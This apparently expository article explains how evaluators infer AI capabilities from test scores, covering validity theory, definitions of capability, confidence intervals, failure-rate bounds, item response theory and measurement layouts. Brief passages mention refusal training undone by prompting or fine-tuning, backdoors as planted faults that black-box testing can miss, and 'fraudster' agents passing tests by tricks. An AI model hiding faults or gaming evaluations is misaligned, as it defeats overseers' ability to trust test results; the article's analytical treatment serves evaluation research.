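# Inferring what an AI system can do from evaluation results

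## From a test score to a claim about capability

In an evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, marks the results and reports a score. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new model improves on the last one, governments and safety researchers use them to find out whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, and customers use them to choose between products. Most of these people use the score to judge what the system can do more broadly, including how it would handle tasks it hasn't been tested on.

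Inferring a capability from a test score can go wrong in two ways. A system may score well without the ability the test was meant to measure, or score badly despite having it. *Performance* is what a system did on the tasks in the test. A *capability* is what the system would reliably do across a stated family of tasks, including untested ones, under stated conditions. Most recent work on the subject concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

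### The parts of an evaluation

In a test of the ability to add two-digit numbers, an *item* is one question, such as the pair 23 and 34, with 57 as the right answer. A language model cannot process the bare pair, so somebody has to choose a wording ("What is 23 + 34?"), and a program has to cut the text into tokens, the word fragments the model operates on. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a sampling procedure turns those scores into an output, often with some randomness. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count all of this among the background conditions of a test, much like the lighting when an appraiser inspects a vase.

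For longer tasks, the model also needs a *harness*, which is software that feeds it the tasks, manages its memory and runs its actions, such as executing code it has written. *Elicitation* is the wider effort to get a system to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Evaluators often put a few solved examples in the prompt or ask the model to write out its intermediate steps, and both techniques raise performance on many tasks.

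It can be unclear whether a test measures a model or the larger system it is part of. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it as adjustable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, and notes that an ability missing from the bare model may appear in the combined system. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The model alone may therefore be unable to coordinate even though the system can, so a capability claim has to specify which of the two it describes.

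Grading compares each output with a success condition. This is trivial for addition, but longer work has many parts, and a grader may check only some of them. In an example from *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), the grader checks whether a script runs but not the state in which it leaves the computer. The score then provides no evidence about the unchecked part. Grading rules can also be too strict. Harding and Sharadin cite a case, found by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because a superficial change in its code formatting made it fail the grading rule. The score is usually the share of items that pass. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different researchers compare their results.

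### The score as a premise

A benchmark cannot measure a capability as directly as a ruler measures length. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks, treats a capability as a *construct*, a quality that people take a system to have but often cannot observe. On this view, a benchmark can only gather evidence about a capability. Its score is one premise among several in an argument about what the system can do.

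Researchers in educational testing worked out how to argue from a test score to a claim about ability long before language models existed. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* takes two ideas from them. Samuel Messick held that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, not a property of the test itself. Michael Kane described a chain of inferences from performance to conclusion, each step needing its own evidence. For a mathematics test, the chain might run from the written answers to a score, then to the score the system would get on all items of that kind, then to a claim about its mathematical ability, and finally to a decision, such as letting the system mark homework. A score of 92 percent can be good evidence of how the system would do on similar items but poor evidence of its mathematical ability.

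A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan vases is informative only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough. Construct validity depends partly on whether the test looks like a sensible match for the ability, whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and whether they diverge from those of tests of different abilities. It also matters how closely the test items resemble the tasks the system will be used for (*ecological validity*), so a test can be valid for one use of a model and not for another.

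*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes checking whether scores for many different abilities relate to each other as theory predicts. Reasoning scores, for example, should correlate with scores for working memory, which theory links to reasoning, but not with scores for social intelligence. Some studies report models with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, which does not fit the theory. The benchmark may not measure reasoning, or a theory of human abilities may not apply to language models, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

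Evaluators can also use a benchmark score without inferring a capability from it. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators need an explicit theory of capability before they interpret a score, considers the view that benchmarks are engineering aids for rapid iteration. That view seems reasonable when a developer is quickly comparing two versions of a model, but it isn't when the same score is used to support a claim about scientific progress. *Position* warns that an unclear inference there can hide failures and inflate confidence.

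### Performance and competence

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky drew an older distinction of this kind between *competence*, the knowledge inside a system, and *performance*, the behaviour that uses that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with slips of the tongue. Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and they fail to follow sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but limited memory and attention cause these mistakes. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

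Telling these situations apart takes an experiment. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may know this and just have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as though surprised. A similar test with chimpanzees had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts cannot produce the sounds, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes that one might feel safer saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language after this experiment.

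Language models have performance constraints of their own. A model that has had only its initial training may be unable to answer in the format a psychological test requires, yet the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers may still reveal the relevant competence, as van Duijn and colleagues note. They warn against reading human-like qualities into a model's output too easily, and equally against dismissing an ability because the system does not exercise it in a human way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) takes its title from the second error.

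The distinction lets an enthusiast blame any failure on some constraint. The work with Nim suggests testing such explanations by naming the constraint, removing it and checking whether the failure persists.

### Two definitions of capability

Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use too generous a standard for capability, something like the view that a model can add if there are some conditions under which it reliably gets sums right. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without doing any addition. Kevin, likewise, could pass his test because he had already seen all the vases with their labels on, or because he was sorting them by wear and the forgeries happened to be more worn.

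Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. A model has a capability when, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across items *if* the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call the if-clause "trying" for short and mean nothing mental by it. Their test for trying is behavioural: the output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the alteration is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. The instructed 57 does not change when 23 becomes 24, so it does not count as an attempt at addition. The evaluator discards every output that fails the test and calculates the success rate among the rest. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this will not always work. In translation, for instance, nearly any change to the input is relevant. Two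 quite different processes can also behave alike under every change an evaluator makes. Researchers may then have to look inside the model.

The definition explains refusals well. Developers train chat models on human preferences to decline harmful requests, but cleverly written prompts or a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the original training left the capability mostly intact and made the models try less often.

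But if such training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, and it would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, though. Harding and Sharadin are not sure the conditional has a definite truth value in this case, and they offer a repair from the philosophy of action. They add the requirement that the model have some action practically available to it that would bring about the result if attempted. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces an output of that sort, so a model with zero probability of doing so lacks the ability. This gives the natural verdict but is not much use to an evaluator, who would discard every output, have no success rate to report, and be unable to tell from a finite number of prompts whether the model would ever make an attempt.

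The other definition, which doesn't refer to trying, treats a capability as a property of behaviour over a whole *task family*, the full set of tasks that the claim is about. A system has the capability if, under the stated conditions, it would get a stated share of those tasks right. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) also treats evaluation as inference about a full family from a strict subset of its tasks, and examines when the subset can be enough.

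A look-up table that stored the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would get every sum right. Under the family definition, the table can add two-digit numbers, though nothing in it adds. This does not refute the definition, because the table could also pass the behavioural test for trying. Harding and Sharadin accept that a Kevin who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. The trouble comes from loosely saying that the table "can add", which suggests a family without limits. If the family includes three-digit numbers, the table fails on every addition that involves one, which is most of them.

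For most questions about AI systems, the family definition is the more practical of the two, provided the claim specifies both the family and the conditions. It can be applied even to the model that never attempts hate speech, which lacks the capability under prompting alone but may have it under conditions that allow further training. Harding and Sharadin's worry still applies to evidence, because a correct answer produced for reasons unrelated to the task is a poor guide to how the model will do on the rest of the family.

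### Inference to the best explanation

The premises of a deduction guarantee its conclusion. If a model solved 92 of 100 problems, we can deduce that it did not fail them all, but little else of interest. Statistical induction goes further using frequencies alone. If the model solved 92 percent of a random sample, it would solve roughly 92 percent of the population from which the sample came. *Inference to the best explanation* also goes beyond the evidence, but it does so by explaining the evidence. The model solved these problems because it has a general method, and a model with a general method will solve others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes it from statistical induction by this appeal to explanation, though it may use frequencies as well. New information can undo such an inference even if the old evidence still holds. Someone who hears that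 Tim and Harry, who were recently bitter enemies, have been jogging together will conclude that they have made up, but may drop the idea on learning that they are former business partners with money matters to settle. Similarly, learning that a benchmark's answers had been online for years can undo the inference from a high score to a general method.

The word "abduction" has two meanings. Charles Sanders Peirce used it for generating hypotheses. Most modern writers use it for justifying one hypothesis over its rivals, which Gilbert Harman called "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper. The discovery of Neptune involved both. Astronomers had found that Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory together with the assumption that there were no further planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently came up with a new hypothesis, that there was an eighth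 planet. They also judged it a better explanation than the rival hypothesis that Newton's theory, with its long record of success, was false.

In its textbook form, the rule is only for choosing from a list of *candidate explanations*. We infer that the one that best explains the evidence is true. Philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation best, but they usually suggest simplicity, generality and fit with established theory. The rule also doesn't cover how to make the list, which may leave out the true explanation.

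### The word-problem example

The figures in this example are invented. A language model solves 92 of 100 school word problems from a published collection. A researcher then writes 20 new problems of the same kind, and the model solves 14. She has thought of three explanations for the lower success rate.

| Candidate explanation | How the model would reach its answers | Predicted success on a new problem |
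|---|---|---|
| General method | It works out how the quantities in the text are related, then calculates | 0.9 |
| Memorised answers | It reproduces answers to problems that were in its training data | 0.3 |
| Reliance on keywords | It picks the operation from cue words, such as "altogether" for addition | 0.5 |

None of the predictions for new problems is 0 or 1, because a system that uses a general method can still make arithmetic errors, a new problem may resemble a memorised one, and cue words sometimes lead to the right answer.

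The three explanations predict the first score equally well. A model would do well on the published collection if it had a general method, if it had memorised the collection, or if it followed keywords and the problems used cue words in the conventional way. The score of 92 therefore gives the researcher no reason to prefer any of the three explanations, and neither would 920 out of 1,000 from the same source. The new problems can help because the explanations make different predictions about them.

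Philosophers debate a similar contrast in real systems. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether language models' behaviour comes entirely from memorisation and a kind of table look-up, or partly from internal states that represent features of the world or the text. He argues that such states play a part, at least in some cases.

The choice between these explanations matters because each supports a claim about a different task family. A general method would work on word problems of all kinds. Memorised answers would work on the published collection and problems that closely resemble it. Relying on keywords would work on any problem, old or new, where "altogether" means addition.

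## Generalising from the tasks tested to the tasks not tested

Some conclusions about untested tasks do not depend on why a model succeeded. If an evaluator draws items at random from a fixed task family, the score on those items estimates the score on the whole family, whether the model has a general method, has memorised answers or follows cue words. Fixing the family and drawing from it at random are both hard in practice, and even when an evaluator does both, some claims about the family would need more testing than is feasible.

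### The error of an average

Suppose a model would get a share p of the family right. Each randomly drawn item then has probability p of being answered correctly, so the score on n items will usually be close to p but not exactly equal to it. The typical gap between the score and p is the *standard error*, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is estimated by using the observed score in place of the unknown p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every benchmark score. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95 percent *confidence interval*, meaning that if many evaluators repeated the procedure, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain p. For a model that solves 92 of 100 random items, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 87 to 97 percent.

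The formula does not include the size of the task family, so 100 random items are as informative about a billion tasks as about ten thousand. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

Few benchmarks are random samples from a larger set of questions. Miller handles this by supposing that the questions came from an unseen, infinite population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, separates two quantities that a score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

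If the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty is the randomness in the model's answers. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate this randomness by sending each prompt to a model many times and recording, for instance, how often it refuses. Enough repetition removes that uncertainty but gives no information about questions outside the set. Miller works out a case in which the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

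The 1.96 rule is also an approximation, and a poor one for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known success rates. At 100 items, the rule's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that is just as easy to compute. For the 14 out of 20 new word problems in the earlier example, the Wilson interval runs from 48 to 85 percent. Calculating it still means treating the researcher's own problems as a random draw.

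### No failures in 300 items

A safety evaluator may run 300 random items and see no failures. The standard error is then zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. The evaluator can instead set an upper bound by finding the highest failure rate that would give at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate is f, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for f gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99 percent.

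Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients were unharmed. For more than 30 cases, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero.

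| Random items, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The 95 percent describes how often the procedure gives a true bound, not the probability that this bound is true. But a Bayesian who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would get almost the same figure and could call it a probability.

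Carter and Woolson also use the formula to work out how many items a study needs. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need 2,995 items without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Even the 1 percent bound allows many failures in a widely used product, since a service that handles a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day and stay within it.

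### Clustered and hand-picked items

These calculations assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP, after allowing for this grouping, was 3.05 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has far fewer questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

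By a formula from survey sampling, taking k items from each source multiplies the variance of the score by roughly 1 + (k − 1)ρ, compared with taking every item from a different source. Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a school maths problem from each template. For the small maths model he used, ρ was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. A confidence interval that treated the problems as independent was about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

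Grouping can also weaken a clean safety result. If the 300 items come from 20 templates, and the model handles all variants of a template alike, the clean run gives only as much evidence as 20 independent items, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 percent.

Evaluators can try to correct for grouping by resampling whole sources from the test, but this fails when there are few sources. In one of Qiu's designs, all 40 tasks came from a single code repository, and the corrected intervals never contained the true score. A single repository can't show how much repositories differ, so Qiu had to estimate that from other systems' results on the same benchmark.

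This design also excluded tasks from nine of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark he used, because only three have at least 40 tasks. Reweighting the drawn tasks therefore cannot give an unbiased estimate for all 500 tasks in the benchmark. Hand-picked items have the same problem, and it is harder to measure. A kind of task that nobody thought of writing cannot be in the test, and adding more items by the same writers may not help. Hand-picked items can still be excellent for finding faults, since one failure proves that the model can fail, but their pass rate is a poor estimate of the pass rate across the whole family of tasks.

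### Many environments at once

A model that does well on average may still do badly for some users, so a capability claim often has to cover several populations or settings. Wu and colleagues work out how much testing this requires. In their framework, a *task* is a distribution over items together with a rule for judging outputs. A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across the task family, such as its average error on each task or its worst average error on any of them. An *evaluation protocol* is a rule for choosing finitely many queries, possibly based on earlier answers, together with a method for turning the results into an estimate. It succeeds if, for every model in a stated class, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

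Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a model's error rate to within ε in each of m environments, such as different groups of customers. If the environments are unrelated, this takes on the order of m/ε² queries. To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine a model whose error rate in each environment is either slightly above or slightly below one half, with a separate coin toss deciding which. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per environment, and queries in one environment give no information about the others. With 1,000 environments and an ε of 5 percentage points, m/ε² is 400,000, up to a constant factor. An evaluator who wants only the worst environment's error rate still needs on the order of m/ε² queries, because any environment might be the worst.

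When environments overlap, the evaluator can draw items from one common pool and use each result many times. An item that is twice as common in an environment as in the pool gets double weight in that environment's average, and an item that never occurs there gets zero weight. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but large weights make it noisy. The χ² divergence measures this noise. It is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the pool, where p is an item's probability in the environment and q is its probability in the pool. The *χ²-radius* V of a family of environments is the largest divergence of any of them from the pool, when the pool is chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² queries are enough.

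If the environments have no items in common, 1 + V equals m and pooling does not reduce the required sample size. But if each environment is a different half of the same pool, with every item in that half equally likely, then every weight is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1 however many environments there are. For 1,000 environments and a δ of 0.05, the required sample size falls from about 1,000/ε² to about 20/ε², again ignoring constants.

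The logarithm of m is unavoidable even for environments that overlap this much. Wu and colleagues also prove that the requirement must grow with V, but their proof assumes that no environment gives vastly more weight than the pool does to very rare items. They do not know whether the result holds without that assumption. When there are infinitely many environments, they use a finite set that approximates all of them closely enough.

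### A model that adds almost perfectly

All these guarantees are about averages, and they hold for any model. Saying that a model can add usually means that it gets every sum right, which is a stronger claim.

A model that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million possible ordered pairs as inputs. If it gets 100 of them wrong, a random test item has a 0.0001 probability of revealing an error, and a test of 1,000 random items has a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, of revealing at least one. More than nine out of ten evaluators who ran this test would therefore report a perfect score. They would need about 30,000 random items for a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

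The perfect score is sound evidence about the average failure rate. It supports an upper bound of 0.3 percent, and the true rate is 0.01 percent. But the faults may not be spread evenly. If all 100 occur when the first number is 437 and the second is between 900 and 999, someone who only adds random numbers to 437 will get a wrong answer one time in ten. Sums with 437 as the first number are a thousand times as common in that person's work as in the test, and this kind of mismatch makes the χ² divergence large.

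Wu and colleagues prove a general limit on what testing can establish about Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1, where a 1 marks an input on which the system fails. The evaluator can query any inputs and wants to estimate, to within M, the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which the system fails. If the number of queries multiplied by (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2ⁿ, no protocol can do this with probability 2/3 for every circuit up to a given size. This holds even if the queries far outnumber the gates.

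In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the circuit is flawless or fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. The block is so small compared with the input space that the queries miss it at least three times in four. When they do, the evaluator sees only passes, just as it would with the flawless circuit, and has to give the same estimate. No single estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, the two possible numbers of failures, so overall the evaluator is off by more than M at least three-eighths of the time. The faults form one block because a small circuit can check whether an input falls between two limits but might be too small to store a list of scattered exceptions.

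By the same argument, a thousand queries about the million sums cannot reliably give the number of wrong pairs to within 120. This is consistent with the guarantee from random sampling, which allows up to about 3,000 wrong pairs after a perfect score. Sampling can show that faults are rare across the family, but not that there are none.

### What assumptions about the model add

For their impossibility result, Wu and colleagues assume *black-box* access, meaning that the evaluator sees only marked results and cannot inspect or modify the system. They also require the protocol to work for every circuit in a rich class, including one built to defeat it. The theorem does not imply that trained language models have hidden blocks of faults. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but haven't proved them. They see a connection to work on the limits of detecting backdoors, which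 are faults that somebody has planted in a model on purpose. A carefully hidden block of faults is a realistic worry in the case of backdoors.

Their framework assumes that the evaluator has full knowledge of the task family. Real evaluators are usually worse off, because nobody has a complete list of "school word problems" or "requests that could help someone do harm".

With a narrower class of models, a small test can support a much broader claim. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. If the evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, 20 passes are strong evidence that it is right on every input, even when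 there are far too many inputs to check.

A similar assumption would make the addition test informative about untested sums. Suppose the model adds column by column and looks up each column in the same 200-entry table, which covers every pair of digits with and without a carry. One wrong entry would make at least 9,400 of the million sums wrong, because many sums use the same entry. A thousand random tests would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing that fault. Without the assumption, they miss the 100 faulty pairs of numbers nine times in ten.

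The perfect score cannot justify the assumption by itself, because a model that adds by columns except on 100 pairs will usually pass the same thousand tests. The assumption needs other support, such as knowledge of how developers trained the model or evidence about its internal workings.

Evaluators often make milder assumptions, usually about how results on different items are related. NIST applied a statistical model based on such assumptions to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, estimating each language model's latent ability and each question's difficulty. When the assumptions fit, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging did. It also provides some ways to check whether they fit.

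## Estimating abilities from patterns of success and failure

Two systems with the same score may have failed on quite different items. One may have missed only the longest problems, and the other a scattering of easy ones. An evaluator who knows which items each system missed can predict its performance on new items better than from the score alone. Evaluators use such patterns to estimate *latent abilities*, unobservable quantities that would explain the successes and failures. Every method of estimating them assumes a theory of how abilities produce answers, and so does reporting a plain percentage, as Jo and Wilson point out in *Position*.

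### Three ways to turn answers into abilities

*Classical test theory*, which dates from the early twentieth century, is the theory behind the plain percentage. It splits an observed score φ into a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error is zero on average and unrelated to the true score, so it cancels out over many parallel versions of a test. In practice, evaluators average over the items and weight them equally.

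*Item response theory* gives each system an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a right answer is

σ(aθ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A larger b lowers the probability for every system, and a larger a makes it rise more steeply with ability. Evaluators usually estimate a and b from the answers of many systems, then find the value of θ that makes one system's answers most probable.

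Suppose two systems each take the same ten items and get six right. All ten items are equally difficult (b = 0), but five discriminate sharply (a = 2) and five weakly (a = 0.5).

| | Sharp items right | Weak items right | Accuracy | Estimated ability θ | Predicted success on a new sharp item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0.57 | 76% |
| System B | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 60% | −0.05 | 48% |

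The estimate depends on the total discrimination of the items a system got right, which is 9 out of a possible 12.5 for system A and 6 for system B. If all ten items had the same discrimination, the two systems would get the same estimate because each solved six, even if one had solved the six hardest. When systems take the same test, more discriminating items earn more credit, but harder items do not, although many people expect them to.

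Difficulty does matter when the tests differ. Jo and Wilson found that a small Qwen model was as accurate at detecting sarcasm as at judging whether any of five words belongs to a category. Its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier.

*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single ability with a checklist of skills. The analyst makes a table of the skills each item requires. A system with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A system that lacks any of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

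Answering 3 + 4 requires addition, and answering 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose that a system has a 10 percent chance of getting a question wrong when it has every skill required, and a 20 percent chance of getting it right when it lacks one or more. The analyst initially assumes a 50 percent chance that the system has mastered each skill, independently of the other. If the system gets 3 + 4 right and 3 + 4 − 1 wrong, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it has mastered addition rises to 72 percent, and the probability that it has mastered subtraction falls to 22 percent.

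This calculation uses an AND rule, under which an item requires every listed skill. An OR rule is for items that a system can solve in several ways, where any one of the listed skills is enough. Under the OR rule, the same two answers would leave the estimate for addition at 50 percent. The item 3 + 4 − 1 clearly needs the AND rule, but the right choice is much less obvious for a question about sarcasm or causation.

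### Errors that do not average out

All three methods treat whatever the abilities leave unexplained as random noise. Jo and Wilson think this is a fairly reasonable assumption for people but a bad one for AI systems, whose accuracy can shift in a consistent direction when an evaluator changes the wording of a question, the sampling settings or the earlier conversation. They add these shifts to the classical formula:

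φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here x is the wording of the item, h the settings and c the context. (The s and g in this formula are unrelated to slips and guesses.) Only ε is noise. If an evaluator uses one wording, one group of settings and one context throughout, the other terms will not cancel out, even in a longer test of the same sort.

To see how large the wording term can be, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used eight tasks, such as choosing the longer of two words or recommending a film similar to four others. For each question, they drew 20 phrasings from a pool of about 150 for that task and shuffled any answer options. For comparison, they also asked each model the original version of each question 20 times.

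Accuracy on the original questions differed from average accuracy on the rephrased ones by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On a rhyming task, the original wording understated the performance of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters but overstated that of the largest Qwen and Gemma models. On a task about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than the largest one with the original wording, and a smaller Gemma model scored higher than a larger one. Averaging over the phrasings reversed both orders.

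Jo and Wilson also ran a smaller trial on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings per question. The gaps were mostly smaller, reaching about 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat more for graduate-level science questions. All these models are now old, and the newest may vary less across rewordings.

Averaging over phrasings corrects for the shifts in score they cause only if those shifts cancel out across all the natural ways of asking a question, and if the evaluator's phrasings resemble that full range, which nobody can list. If the program that generates the phrasings favours a style that suits one model, that model's average will converge to its true score plus a bias, however many phrasings the evaluator adds.

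The capability claim also determines whether a change in score due to wording counts as an error. If the claim covers questions as ordinary users would phrase them, sensitivity to wording is part of what the evaluator wants to know. If it covers one fixed prompt in a company's software, the relevant score is the one on that prompt.

The choice of theory may matter less for ranking systems than this suggests. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, percentages and item response theory generally ranked the seven models in the same order, though item response theory separated them more clearly and needed fewer questions.

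### Working from the demands of each task

Another drawback of item response theory for AI is that it estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of a population of systems, so adding new systems can change the ability estimates for old ones. Psychologists can tolerate this because human populations change slowly, but the population of AI systems changes every few months.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by specifying in advance what each item demands. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) does this with *measurement layouts*. A layout is a network of formulas that links the features of a task, such as the distance to a reward, to a system's abilities and biases, and then to its chance of success.

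The main example concerns *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. An agent in a simulated 3D arena has to find a reward hidden behind one of three walls, with ramps in the way. If it fails, it may not understand that the reward still exists, may have forgotten which wall to go to, or may be bad at getting over ramps. One failure is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

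The layout gives each component of the task a probability of success, based on the margin between the agent's ability and the task's demand. For object permanence, the demand is the number of hiding places multiplied by the time the reward is out of sight. The layout subtracts this demand from the agent's ability, converts the result to a probability and multiplies it by a separate probability for memory. If nothing hides the reward, the layout sets the whole component to 1. It then multiplies the components together, because good navigation cannot make up for poor eyesight, or vice versa.

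Suppose an agent sees and navigates well enough to succeed on 90 percent of tasks with the reward in plain view, and has a 90 percent chance of remembering the right wall (both numbers are invented). Multiplying these shows that with perfect object permanence, it would find a hidden reward in about 81 percent of trials. If it finds the reward in only 10 percent, the factor for object permanence must be about 0.12. The evaluator can conclude that object permanence is the weak point and predict failure on new tasks that hide the reward for a long time. Burden and colleagues call this *triangulation*. Their software estimates all the abilities together, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

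They first tried a simple layout, with navigation and vision as its only abilities, on 68 agents entered in the Animal-AI Olympics competition. One agent, with 54 percent accuracy, did worse as rewards became smaller and more distant, and the layout gave it middling abilities. Another, with 36 percent accuracy, had failures that depended little on size or distance, so the layout gave it low abilities and a higher noise level. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 percent of the time, the layout predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's overall success rate did.

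Nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so for object permanence Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One simulated the results of 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results alone. The second team described about 75 percent of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying specific weaknesses in agents that had object permanence. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. The layout did not include that strategy, and the strategy produced results like those of agents with object permanence.

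Each estimated ability could be compared with its true value on a scale from 0 to 1. For object permanence, the typical error was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

### General scales

Someone with detailed knowledge of the tasks has to build each layout by hand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales meant to suit any text-based task. There are 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover *volume*, which depends on how long a task takes a competent person, and *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have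 appeared before. Atypicality is meant to catch memorised answers.

A question can be high on one scale and low on another. In the Sally-Anne test, the test-taker must predict where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest the test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The ratings showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their designers claim. Questions from a civil service examination, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range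 of demand that they could not distinguish moderate from high ability.

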